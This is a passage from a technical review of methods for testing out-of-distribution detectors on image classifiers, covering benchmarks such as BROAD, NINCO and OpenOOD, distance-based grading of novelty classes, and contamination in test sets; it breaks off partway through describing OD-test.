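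ALOOC was very good at detecting snow on traffic signs but worse than chance at detecting fog on them. On CIFAR-10, it detected fog fairly well but could not detect snow. A tester who had tried only snowy traffic signs might have concluded that ALOOC can detect bad weather in general.

The paper's separate error rates are harder to interpret. On the traffic signs, ALOOC has a false positive rate of 0% in the snow test and 93% in the fog test, while its false negative rate is 29% in both. If "positive" means an alarm, this is strange, because the rate of false alarms on ordinary pictures shouldn't depend on whether the other pictures contain snow or fog. The paper probably swapped the false positive and false negative columns, an easy mistake given the conflicting conventions described earlier. The Matthews coefficient is the same either way, so it is safer to use.

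Ferreira and colleagues also measured how the network performed on ordinary pictures when a monitor could cancel its answers. The monitors cancelled many correct answers, which lowered the coefficient from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64 on the German signs, and from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64 on CIFAR-10.

These results may understate how well the detectors can work. The classifier was a small, old-fashioned network, and Ferreira and colleagues had to devise some of the alarm thresholds because the original papers gave none. For ODIN, they used the lowest confidence it gave to any training picture. A detector that ranks pictures well can still do badly if its threshold is poor.

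BROAD avoids this problem by using AUROC. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested 17 existing detection scores on two ImageNet classifiers, a ViT and an older convolutional network, ResNet-50. They also built an ensemble that combines several scores. Here are five of the results for ViT, with AUROC in percent:

| Detector | Novel classes | Adversarial attacks | Synthetic images | Corruptions | Multiple labels |
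|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.56 | 58.45 | 64.78 | 78.62 | 71.93 |
| Energy | 95.52 | 59.72 | 65.91 | 83.83 | 71.27 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.17 | 85.64 | 72.45 | 95.55 | 26.06 |
| DICE (ignores the less important weights in the last layer) | 55.70 | 78.29 | 77.84 | 86.67 | 61.23 |
| Ensemble | 94.97 | 82.67 | 78.45 | 92.76 | 73.27 |

The energy detector is excellent on novel classes but only a little better than chance on adversarial attacks. DICE shows nearly the opposite pattern. The Mahalanobis detector does well on everything except pictures with several known objects, where its score of 26.06 is far below chance. It therefore tends to rate these pictures as more familiar than ordinary ones.

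Guille-Escuret and colleagues blame the literature's focus on novel classes. One method they discuss, CSI, multiplies its score by the length of the network's feature vector. This helps detect novel classes, whose vectors tend to be shorter than those of familiar pictures. But an adversarial attack may produce an unusually long vector, and the multiplication would then make the attack harder to detect.

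The paper's ensemble fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the scores that several detectors give to familiar pictures, so it can react to an unusual combination of scores even when each one is ordinary by itself. It rarely beats the best detector for a given type of shift. On ViT, however, it doesn't score very low on any of the five types, and its average across them is 6.86 points above that of the best single detector. The paper claims a gain of 4.04 points on ResNet-50, but its table gives the ensemble 73.87 and SHE 71.93, a difference of only 1.94.

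The paper's statement that existing methods "excel in detecting novel classes" fits ViT much better than ResNet-50, on which the best single detector scored only 81.55. Most of the drop comes from one dataset, ImageNet-O, whose creators selected pictures that a ResNet-50 had confidently mislabelled. The energy detector on ResNet-50 scored 90.63 on plant photographs from iNaturalist and 89.03 on another set of unseen objects, but only 41.75 on ImageNet-O.

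BROAD also bears on the earlier argument over whether monitors should look for unfamiliar inputs or for errors. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that detectors kept much the same ranking when they counted only the attacked and corrupted pictures that the network got wrong, and suggest that there may be no need to sacrifice one aim for the other. Their results for ordinary ImageNet pictures give reason to doubt this. The Mahalanobis detector, which was strong on attacks and corruptions with ViT, had an AUROC of 54.93 for separating the network's mistakes on these pictures from its correct answers, compared with 89.16 for maximum softmax probability.

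### Each class should have its own cause

A low score is useful only if the tester can tell what the detector missed, so the inputs in each class should differ from the training data in one way that no other class shares. Guille-Escuret and colleagues show how to check this. Their pictures with several known objects come from COCO, a collection whose pictures also differ from ImageNet's in angle, distance and brightness, so a detector could react to any of these differences instead of the extra objects.

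They therefore made a control set of 2,000 COCO pictures, each with only one of the relevant objects. With ViT, the energy detector's AUROC was 71.27 on the pictures with several objects and 56.65 on the control set, so the extra objects account for most of its success. For a Mahalanobis detector that used only the network's early features, the figures were 63.43 and 61.38, so its scores depended almost entirely on something else.

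The Monitizer tree follows this rule best in its generated classes, where the tester makes a single known change to a digit and uses the unaltered digit as the control. SVHN follows it much less well, because its house numbers differ from MNIST digits in colour, background and typeface, and parts of neighbouring digits often appear at the edges. If a monitor detects an SVHN image, the tester can't tell which difference caused the detection.

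The top level of the tree also separates pictures that share a cause, because it sorts them by how the tester obtained them and not by what is wrong with them. Artificial snow on a photograph would count as a perturbation, while a real photograph of a snowy road would count as an unseen environment. A tester who wants to know whether a monitor can detect snow would have to look in both branches, and would do better to compare the two sets directly, which would also show whether artificial snow is a good substitute for real snow.

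"Wrong prediction" has a different problem, since it names an effect. Attacks don't always succeed, and BROAD's AutoAttack pictures still received the right label about half the time, even though they were made specifically to fool ViT. Many wrong predictions also have nothing to do with attacks. The tester could call this branch "adversarial attack" and put ordinary mistakes in a separate class, as Hashemi and colleagues did.

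Some inputs are unfamiliar for two reasons, however carefully the tester defines the classes. *What Does Really Count* (Breitenstein, 2023) mentions a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossing the street in heavy overexposure or bad weather. If such combinations matter, they need their own class. Without one, a result for "overexposure" may depend on how many pedestrians were in the pictures.

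### The classes should match the hazards

It is better to choose test inputs by first considering what could go wrong where the network will be used. Testers tend to use the datasets they already have, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are easy to get.

Suppose the MNIST network reads handwritten amounts on cheques. It might receive an empty box, two digits squeezed into one box, a crossed-out digit, a letter or a bad scan. The Monitizer tree covers the bad scan with blur and noise, and KMNIST is a reasonable substitute for the letter. The tree has no class for the empty box, the squeezed digits or the crossed-out digit. The empty box would fit well under Ferreira and colleagues' anomalies, and the squeezed digits under BROAD's multiple labels.

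The tree has two datasets for the new world, but their images, such as frogs and woven cloth, are unlikely to appear on a cheque. Inversion, however, might be important here. MNIST digits are light on a dark background, so a scan of dark ink on white paper arrives inverted if someone forgets a processing step. Testing inversion would probably be a waste of time for a network that labels colour photographs.

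For a car, the largest gap is at the scene level. The fallen tree and the crowd consist of things the network knows, photographed clearly, so they resemble neither the generated classes nor an unseen object. Breitenstein and colleagues wrote their examples almost as stage directions so that others could go out and record them. Recording them takes much more work than adding noise to a file.

No list of classes will cover every unfamiliar input. Breitenstein and colleagues warn against training a detector on examples of unseen objects, because it may then find only similar ones. For the same reason, a tester should hold some classes back while tuning a monitor. Good results on those classes are better evidence that the monitor can handle inputs nobody thought of than good results on the classes used for tuning.

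### Each class needs enough pictures, from enough places

With few pictures, a detection rate is largely luck. Monitizer can report a confidence interval for each rate:

$$\hat p \pm Z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of pictures and $Z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a monitor detects 80% of a class, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 pictures, 2.5 with 1,000 and 0.8 with 10,000.

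Collected classes may have too few examples, but generated ones rarely do, because every test digit can be altered to make another example. In Azeem and colleagues' results for MNIST, every detection rate on a collected dataset is a whole percentage, while most rates on generated data have decimals. This suggests that they used about 100 pictures from each collected dataset, which is too few to tell whether a monitor that scores 85% is better than one that scores 80%.

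The formula is also unreliable when the measured detection rate is near 0% or 100%. If a monitor detects none of 100 pictures, the formula gives a margin of zero, as though the true rate were certain to be 0%. But a monitor that detects up to about 3% of such pictures would still have at least a 5% chance of missing all 100.

More pictures from the same source help only up to a point. Ten thousand KMNIST characters would give a very precise rate for KMNIST but little information about Greek letters. Breitenstein and colleagues similarly want testers to evaluate domain shifts with more than one new domain. The energy detector scored 90.63 on one set of novel classes and 41.75 on another, which shows how much a result can depend on the set chosen. In the MNIST tree, the unseen environment class contains only SVHN, so its result applies only to house numbers.

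### Kinds have no built-in order

Each branch of the tree represents a kind of change. The left-to-right order, from noise to a completely new world, doesn't rank the changes by size, so noise isn't necessarily a smaller change than a new object.

The tester chooses how much noise to add. A trace leaves a 7 perfectly readable, while enough leaves only speckle. A neat KMNIST character could be much closer to a digit than that speckle is. Azeem and colleagues note that the alteration has to be strong enough to turn an ordinary picture into an OOD one, but the class name doesn't include how strong it was. Ferreira and colleagues usefully include the strength in the names of their test sets, as in "snow (5)".

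Corruptions of the same nominal strength differ greatly in their effect on accuracy. BROAD uses the highest of five settings for all its corruptions. ResNet-50 classifies about 74% of clean pictures correctly, but at this setting brightness reduced its accuracy to 56% and Gaussian noise to 6%.

Breitenstein and colleagues order their levels, from pixel to scenario, by what they call the theoretical complexity of detection. They judge how hard each level should be but don't test this by experiment. A bear in plain view might well be easier to detect than a few dead pixels.

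Ranking the classes by how well a detector does wouldn't show which are nearer to the training data either, because the ranking can change with the network. In BROAD, the energy detector's AUROC with ViT was 91.20 for Gaussian noise and 98.69 for iNaturalist's unseen plants. With ResNet-50, it was 97.86 for the noise and 90.63 for the plants. Both tests used the same plant pictures and the same recipe for the noise. To call one class nearer to the training data than another, a tester has to choose a measure of distance and apply it to the inputs themselves.

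## Ordering novelty classes by distance from the training data

Near, mid and far OOD are levels of increasing distance from the training data. The words mean little until the tester names the measure of distance, because a dataset can be near by one measure and far by another. Researchers use four kinds:

- an expert's judgement of how the inputs differ
- the strength of a distortion that the tester controls
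- distance in the feature space of a separate network
- difficulty for the network under test

### Expert judgement

In the simplest method, the tester writes a rule for each level and assigns each candidate dataset to a level by inspection, without any calculation. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, has two levels. A near-OOD dataset has only semantic shift, so its pictures show new things in a familiar style. A far-OOD dataset also has an obvious covariate shift.

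For a CIFAR-10 network, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs from ImageNet. The far sets include SVHN (house numbers), close-ups of textures, and Places365 (scenes). Zhang and colleagues note that most of the OOD datasets in earlier research would count as far. The averages in those papers therefore mostly describe how well detectors recognise images that are obviously unlike the training data.

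The rule is easy to apply to CIFAR-10 but harder to apply to MNIST. *OpenOOD* counts FashionMNIST as near because its background style resembles that of the digits. This classification is as debatable as FashionMNIST's place in the Monitizer tree. House numbers meet neither definition, because for an MNIST network they have covariate shift without semantic shift.

Some experts use three levels, such as the near, mid and far test sets of COOD, a detector for biodiversity images. With a butterfly classifier, a tester might call a butterfly species outside the training classes near, a beetle mid and a parked car far. A biologist could defend that order from the family tree of species, but the tree doesn't show how similar the pictures look. A moth that resembles a butterfly from the training classes may be harder to tell apart from it than a close relative with different markings.

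A tester can also grade individual labels instead of whole datasets. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) did this with ImageNet and Places365, counting each label as in-distribution or out-of-distribution according to how similar its meaning was to the training data. Different techniques for judging similarity produced different benchmarks, and the detectors' measured performance depended on the technique used.

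### The strength of a distortion

With generated data, the tester can control the distance directly. The tester picks one distortion, chooses several strengths in advance, applies each to the same ID pictures and records the detection rate at each strength. Guérin and colleagues' brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4 form such a scale, although they used it to measure the classifier's accuracy.

Every level contains the same pictures, so only the strength of the distortion can explain a difference between levels. No other method offers such a clean comparison. But the scale applies to one distortion at a time. "Blur 3" and "noise 3" share a number only because the software's developers assigned it to both, and the ResNet-50 results in the previous section show how much the effects of two distortions at the same setting can differ.

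Increasing a distortion can even make a picture more familiar. An 8 rotated by 90 degrees lies on its side and looks odd, but at 180 degrees it looks like an ordinary 8 again. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a detector may well accept it as familiar even though the classifier will mislabel it. It is therefore worth looking at some of the pictures before grading rotation by angle.

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, includes a scale of this kind for surgical video, based on levels of smoke. Surgeons produce smoke when they cut or seal tissue with heat, so it is a realistic hazard for a network that analyzes the video. Smoke leaves the organs and instruments unchanged, so it is a covariate shift.

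Real smoke is harder to use than artificial blur because the tester can't set its strength and has to sort existing frames by how much smoke they contain. Smoky frames may also come from a different stage of the operation, with different tissue and instruments in view, and a detector could react to those differences instead of the smoke. Comparing each smoky frame with a clear one from a few seconds earlier would reduce this problem.

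### Distance in another network's features

Expert judgement is hard to repeat exactly, and distortion strength doesn't apply to collected data. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) replaced both with a calculation based on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each picture or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and inputs with similar content tend to have similar embeddings.

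They computed embeddings for the training data and eight OOD datasets, scaled each embedding to length 1, and measured the distance from the training data to each OOD dataset in four ways.

The Fréchet distance treats each dataset as a Gaussian cloud with a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FD}^2 = \|\mu_{\text{ID}}-\mu_{\text{OOD}}\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{ID}}+\Sigma_{\text{OOD}}-2\big(\Sigma_{\text{ID}}^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{\text{OOD}}\,\Sigma_{\text{ID}}^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right)$$

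The first term is the squared distance between the centres. The second is zero if the clouds have the same spread and grows as the spreads diverge.

The Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, doesn't assume a Gaussian shape. It compares the average similarity of pairs within each dataset with that of pairs across the two:

$$\text{KID}^2 = \bar k(\text{ID},\text{ID}) + \bar k(\text{OOD},\text{OOD}) - 2\,\bar k(\text{ID},\text{OOD}), \qquad k(u,v) = \left(\frac{u\cdot v}{d}+1\right)^3$$

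Here $d$ is the number of entries in an embedding and $\bar k$ is the average of $k$ over pairs of pictures. If the datasets come from the same source, pairs across them are as similar as pairs within them, so the result is close to zero.

The other two measures use the classifier's labels. For the image-centroid distance, the researchers took each label and averaged the embeddings of its training pictures, then measured how far each OOD picture was from the nearest average. The text distance works the same way but replaces the average image embedding with the label's name, which they put into 80 stock phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

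Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier put the four measures for each OOD dataset on a common scale, so that none would dominate, and sorted the datasets into three groups with k-means. This algorithm starts with three provisional centres, assigns each dataset to the closest one, moves each centre to the average of its datasets, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

These are the results for seven of the eight datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the training data:

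| OOD dataset | KID × 1,000 | Fréchet | Image centroid | Text | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.79 | Near |
| TinyImageNet | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.81 | Near |
| iSUN (scenes) | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.79 | Mid |
| LSUN-C (crops from scenes) | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Mid |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.77 | Mid |
| Textures | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.06 | 0.82 | Far |
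| Places365 (scenes) | 2.1 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 0.83 | Far |

The image-centroid column probably lists angles in radians. The paper's appendix defines the measure as one minus the cosine, but the main text calls it an angular distance, and the values fit an angle better.

The measures give different orders. House numbers have the largest Fréchet distance in the table, but their image-centroid distance is moderate and their text distance is the smallest, so they are in the mid group. TinyImageNet is in the near group overall, although its image-centroid distance is larger than that of any mid dataset.

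A dataset's level also depends on the training data. SVHN is mid for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but far for TinyImageNet, where its Fréchet distance is 0.79 and no other dataset exceeds 0.50. Textures and Places365 are far for the CIFAR networks but mid for TinyImageNet.

Part of that change comes from the grouping, not the distances. iSUN is almost as far from TinyImageNet as it is from CIFAR-100, with Fréchet distances of 0.381 and 0.383, image-centroid distances of 0.706 and 0.713, and nearly equal values on the other two measures. Yet iSUN falls in the near level for TinyImageNet and the mid level for CIFAR-100. K-means sorts the datasets relative to one another, and SVHN is so far from TinyImageNet that the others look close by comparison. Adding or removing one dataset could therefore change another's level, so a tester should publish the distances alongside the levels.

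### How stable the levels are

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated the measurements with three versions of CLIP and compared the resulting orders by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For the three measures that use only pictures, the correlation was at least 0.83 in every comparison. The text distance was much less stable. Its correlation averaged 0.58 and fell to −0.33 in one comparison for CIFAR-100, so the researchers advise against using it alone.

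They also left out each of the four measures in turn, for every training dataset and version of CLIP. The order based on the remaining three always had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the original order, and leaving out the text distance didn't move any dataset to another level. Ward clustering gave the same groups as k-means in all 12 combinations of training dataset and CLIP version, and average-linkage clustering gave the same groups in eight.

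The evidence for exactly three levels is weaker. The researchers used the silhouette score, which is higher when datasets are close to their own group and far from the next one. Three groups averaged 0.46, only slightly above the 0.45 for two. They rejected four groups because in every combination at least one group would contain a single dataset, but the far group for TinyImageNet already contains only SVHN. On ImageNet, the same procedure produced two groups.

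All these checks test whether another tester would get the same levels. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that neither the choice of measures nor the agreement between CLIP versions shows whether the levels match how hard the datasets are for a classifier. They also warn that CLIP is poor at fine distinctions, such as those between flower species or aircraft variants. In industrial inspection, models like CLIP respond more to the type of part than to a scratch on it, so a set of scratched parts may appear very close to a set of clean ones.

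### What a third level can reveal

A middle level is useful if it separates datasets on which different detectors do best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this by ranking the detectors in many runs and finding which ones tied for first, meaning their average ranks didn't differ statistically significantly.

For a vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as its training data, they first used the two levels from OpenOOD. Eight detectors tied for first place on the far datasets, which is little help to someone who has to choose one. With three levels, a single detector led on the mid datasets and two others on the far ones:

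| Levels | Datasets in the group | Detectors tied for first place |
|---|---|---|
| Two: far | SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Eight, including the three below |
| Three: mid | SVHN, iSUN, two versions of LSUN | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Three: far | Textures, Places365 | Residual and ViM |

Kernel PCA reconstruction error measures how much is lost when an input's features are rebuilt from the main patterns in the training features. Residual measures the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data, and ViM combines the Residual score with the energy score.

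The comparison isn't quite fair to the two-level scheme because its run left out iSUN and both versions of LSUN, which make up most of the mid group. The clear winner on the mid datasets may therefore be due more to the extra data than to the extra level. The far groups are easier to compare because they differ only by SVHN. Adding SVHN to Textures and Places365 raised the number of tied detectors from two to eight. This is reasonable evidence that different detectors do well on SVHN and that it belongs in a separate group, although the two runs also used slightly different lists of detectors.

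The exact winners are less certain because the researchers compared every pair of detectors without correcting for the number of tests, so some differences will look significant by chance. When they applied a correction to the three-level results for all their networks, the average number of detectors tied for first place rose from 2.8 to 5.0. The original winners always stayed in the tie, but other detectors joined them in 34 of 48 cases. A tester can therefore trust that kernel PCA is among the best detectors on the mid datasets, but not that it is better than all the others.

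### Difficulty for the network under test

Instead of measuring distance, a tester can ask which unfamiliar inputs the network finds hardest. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, built a scale this way for 525 ImageNet classifiers. They took unseen objects from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 20,000 further labels, and followed these steps for each network:

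1. Remove unsuitable labels. A network that knows "brown bear" isn't wrong about a picture labelled "bear", and a picture of a pool table probably contains a pool ball, which the network also knows.
2. Take 200 pictures for each remaining label, 150 for grading and 50 for testing.
3. Average the network's confidence on the 150 grading pictures. A high average means that the network confidently mistakes the object for something it knows.
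4. Sort the labels by this average and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring labels.
5. Choose 11 groups at equal intervals along the order, from level 0 (easiest) to level 10 (hardest), and measure AUROC using the 50 test pictures for each label.

For example, suppose a network's average confidence is 0.20 on chairs, 0.35 on teapots, 0.60 on wolves and 0.85 on a rare butterfly, and each group holds two labels. From easiest to hardest, the groups are chairs and teapots, teapots and wolves, and wolves and the butterfly.

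Using different pictures for grading and testing guards against chance errors. If the network happens to be unusually confident on the 150 teapot pictures used for grading, the tester will overestimate how hard teapots are to detect. Measuring AUROC on the same 150 pictures would repeat the error and seem to confirm the grade.

Galil and colleagues tailored the scale to each network because a fixed set of hard pictures can be unfair. ImageNet-O, for example, was built to fool ResNet-50. Of the 525 networks, ResNet-50 did worst on it, and many others did quite well. A poor score on ImageNet-O may therefore reflect little more than the network's similarity to ResNet-50.

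The tailored scales also show how much an object's difficulty varies between networks. Most of the unseen objects appeared at each of the 11 levels for at least one of the 525 networks. With so many networks, a few odd ones could account for some of the spread, but the result suggests that most objects aren't hard or easy in themselves. The viceroy butterfly is one exception. It looks almost exactly like the monarch butterfly, which ImageNet includes, and every network labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

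### Grading by the detector's own scores

The detector in this study is maximum softmax probability, and the difficulty levels come from the same confidence values. Galil and colleagues found that AUROC fell for every network as the level rose, until it was close to chance at level 10. This result was almost inevitable, because a label reaches level 10 only if the detector tends to accept it.

Such a scale can't explain why an input is hard, or show whether distant inputs are easier to detect, since it contains no independent measure of distance. Its levels also depend on the collection of unseen objects. Even an excellent detector has a level 10, made up of the objects it handles worst, and level 10 from a collection of furniture may be easier than level 3 from a collection of butterflies.

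This ordering is still useful for studying one network in detail. Galil and colleagues suggest that a developer of an entertainment app might care most about the middle level, while a developer of a medical system might care about level 10. They found that replacing maximum softmax probability with ODIN raised the AUROC of one large vision transformer by 0.4% at level 0 but by 9% at level 10. Some networks showed the opposite pattern, and ODIN made detection worse for others. A developer who knows which level matters can use such results to choose a detector.

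Galil and colleagues also found a weakness in CLIP when they tested it as a classifier. The best version of CLIP had a higher average AUROC across the levels than 96% of the other networks, but at level 10 it was below the median. They suspect this is because CLIP matches pictures to label names, and "viceroy butterfly" is very close in wording to "monarch butterfly". If they are right, the same weakness could distort CLIP's text distances for closely related objects.

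Comparing two networks is harder because each gets its own test. Galil and colleagues argue that the results at level 10, which contains each network's hardest labels, are still comparable. Suppose network A has an AUROC of 0.60 on its own hardest labels and network B has 0.55 on its own. A should score at least 0.60 on any other group of labels, including B's hardest, where B scores 0.55.

The argument is clever, but it doesn't show that A is the better network overall, because B might score 0.90 on the labels that are hardest for A. It also assumes that the labels with the highest average confidence have the lowest AUROC, which isn't always true. For example, a network might have a confidence of 0.62 on every ID picture, 1.00 and 0.40 on two pictures of one unseen object, and 0.65 on each of two pictures of another. The first object has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.65, so it ranks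 as harder on the scale. But the detector ranks one of its pictures correctly and neither of the second object's, so the AUROC is 0.5 for the first object and 0 for the second.

When Galil and colleagues tested ODIN and other detectors, they built a new scale for each one. A shared scale based on maximum softmax probability would have tested every detector on the inputs that method handled worst, without accounting for its rivals' weaknesses. With separate scales, however, two detectors at level 10 may be tested on different objects. Comparing how well they spot a particular hazard therefore requires testing both on the same images.

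### Does farther mean easier?

Researchers often assume that novel classes are harder to detect the closer they are to the training data. Zhang and colleagues describe near-OOD detection as more difficult, and Galil and colleagues say that many popular test sets are easy because they don't resemble the training data. This is a sensible rule of thumb, and the viceroy butterfly fits it well.

The nearest-neighbour paper's CIFAR-10 results, described earlier, include a clear exception to the rule that farther datasets are easier to detect. The energy detector missed far more of SVHN's house numbers than of LSUN-C's scene crops, and the Mahalanobis detector did the reverse. Whichever dataset a tester ranks as farther, one of the two detectors did much worse on it than on the nearer one. Three of the four CLIP measures place SVHN farther from CIFAR-10 than LSUN-C, so by those measures the energy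 detector breaks the rule.

The order of difficulty of the unseen objects differs among the 525 classifiers. A fixed measure of distance, such as CLIP distance, ranks the objects in only one order, so it cannot match all of theirs.

One reason may be that some scores depend on the size of a network's features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that the energy detector's logits grow with the length of the feature vector, so a very foreign input can look familiar if its features are unusually large. Suppose an ID picture has logits of 5, 1 and 1, which gives an energy of −5.04. A foreign picture with logits of 3, 2 and 2 has a higher energy, −3.55, and correctly looks less familiar. If its feature vector were twice as long in the same direction, its logits would be about 6, 4 and 4 and its energy would be −6.24. It would then look more familiar than the ID picture, even though the network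 is no better at recognising it.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest another reason, which they haven't tested. A classifier may rely on cues such as texture, colour or background. If it recognises leopards mainly by their spots, it might label a close-up of spotted cloth as a leopard with high confidence, even though CLIP would place the cloth far from any animal. A near input could also be easy to detect if it lacks the cue the classifier relies on. They propose grouping OOD datasets by how well detectors perform on networks kept out of the analysis, and comparing those groups with the CLIP levels.

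A tester can do something similar with a single network by recording the CLIP distance and the network's average confidence for each novelty class. Classes close to the training data are expected to be hard to detect. High average confidence on a distant class is worth investigating, because the network may be responding to something other than the object.

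## Preparing the test data and setting the alarm threshold

The detection rate and distance of a novelty class are reliable only if its pictures really are OOD, but in many popular test sets a large share of the pictures aren't.

### Known objects in the OOD data

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked the test sets researchers most often use with ImageNet classifiers. It searched 400 random pictures from each set for anything that fits one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, even in the background, and left unclear pictures out of the count.

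| OOD test set | Share of pictures with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy half | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard half | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' benchmark | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
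| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps with an ImageNet label. For example, Places has a hayfield category, and ImageNet has a hay label. In other cases the category is new, but the picture also contains a known object, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky or a plate beside a table knife.

A test set can still contain known objects after the overlapping categories are removed. Earlier researchers had dropped four categories from Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", because ImageNet has labels for honeycombs and spider webs. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in about 20% of the remaining pictures. Pictures in the "striped" category, for instance, often show zebras.

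Galil and colleagues also removed unsuitable labels before grading unseen objects by difficulty, but well over a third of their pictures still contained something from ImageNet. This probably affects their hardest levels most, because they graded a label as hard when the network was confident about its pictures. That confidence is justified when a picture contains an object the network was trained to recognize.

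### What cleaning changes

One picture in the audit shows a flying fox, a large bat that ImageNet has no label for, with oranges in the background. A ViT recognised the oranges with high confidence. This answer was right, since ImageNet has a label for oranges, but a test that counts the picture as OOD records a miss. ResNet-50, a weaker network, wrongly labelled the picture "squirrel monkey", but its low confidence raised an alarm, so the same test records a success.

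Bitterwolf and colleagues measured FPR95 before and after removing the contaminated pictures, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID pictures. These are the results for one ViT on the two worst sets:

| Detector | Places, all | Places, cleaned | Species, all | Species, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.5% | 39.9% | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% | 49.5% | 16.3% |

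The two detectors look equally poor on the full Places sample, but Mahalanobis is clearly better on the cleaned one. Judging from the figures, Mahalanobis also accepted slightly more of the pictures that the researchers removed, roughly 74% compared with 71% for the other detector. Accepting a picture of a known object is usually correct, but the original test counted it as a mistake.

Contamination also limits how good a score can get. If 59.5% of the pictures show known objects and a perfect detector accepts 95% of those, its FPR95 is about 57%. A researcher who saw that figure would probably conclude the detector had failed.

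The cleaned figures have a weakness too, because they are based on few pictures. The Places sample shrank to about 150, so the gap between 39.9% and 32.0% is about 12 pictures.

The audit's definition is also strict. Someone who wants to know what animal is in the flying fox picture would want an alarm, whatever is behind the animal. The 59.5% share therefore doesn't mean that most pictures in Places look familiar overall. But pictures like this are bad test material even under a looser definition, because a tester can't say whether an alarm is right without knowing which object matters.

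### Building a clean set

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult test set without checking the pictures by hand. Software that could filter the pictures correctly would already be able to do the task being tested. They therefore inspected every picture themselves when they built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes.

The researchers first chose candidate classes and checked the definitions. A northern elephant seal qualifies because it isn't a sea lion, which has visible ears. A Sumatran orangutan doesn't qualify because ImageNet's label includes the word "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species, so a network could fairly apply it to both. The researchers then removed every picture that showed any part of a known object and every picture they were unsure about.

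Because 1,000 labels are too many to remember, the checkers saw a ViT's five most likely labels next to each picture. This sensible aid may have introduced a small bias. The checkers were more likely to notice a known object if the ViT had recognised it, so any remaining contamination may count against other networks more than against the ViT.

Smaller tests also need checking for contamination. Azeem and colleagues excluded a German traffic sign with a truck on it from their tests of a CIFAR-10 network, which has a truck class. They suggest finding such cases by comparing the network's predictions with the supposedly OOD pictures. This is quick but finds only objects that the network recognises, so it's also worth reading the list of categories. Signs that ban trucks show one by design, so a tester may have to remove a whole type of sign, not just one picture.

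Cleaned sets still challenge good detectors, though less than the early results suggested. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), the best of 21 detectors on a recent large network had an FPR95 of 12.2% on the cleaned samples from Bitterwolf and colleagues' audit, 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, another set built to avoid known objects.

### Novel classes in the training data

The opposite mistake is to leave examples of a class meant to be novel in the data the detector learns from. Suppose a tester has a network trained on ten digits and decides to treat the 7s as OOD. If the 7s stay in the reference set of a nearest-neighbour detector, every new 7 will lie close to an old one and get a low score. The detector is working correctly, but it will appear to miss almost every 7 in the test.

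*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) finds that this kind of leak can reverse the scores, so that the "novel" class looks more familiar than the normal ones. An existing check looks for novel inputs mixed in among the normal ones in the network's features, but it misses this leak because the leaked class can form a neat cluster of its own. The tester therefore has to check directly that the data used to fit the detector contains no examples of the class.

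It is harder to check what a network was trained on before the tester got it. Many networks are trained on a much larger collection first, and then on ImageNet. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD detection, warns that such networks may have been trained on images like those in NINCO, which would inflate their results.

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for this effect with ImageNet-21K, a collection with almost 22,000 labels. They split NINCO's classes into those that overlap with ImageNet-21K's labels and those that don't, and found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K didn't help noticeably more on the overlapping classes. This is reassuring about ImageNet-21K, but the result may not hold for networks that learned from huge, uncatalogued collections of web pictures.

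### Tuning on the class that the test uses

Most detectors have settings, such as ODIN's temperature or the alarm threshold, and a good result on the class used to tune them is weak evidence of how well the detector will handle other inputs. Using different pictures of that class for the final test keeps the tester from fitting the detector to individual pictures, but the settings are still tuned to one kind of novelty.

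Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, propose a remedy called OD-test, which uses three datasets. With MNIST digits as the ID data, for example, a tester could tune on FashionMNIST's clothes and test on NotMNIST's printed letters. For maximum softmax probability, the steps are:

1. Train the classifier on the digits.
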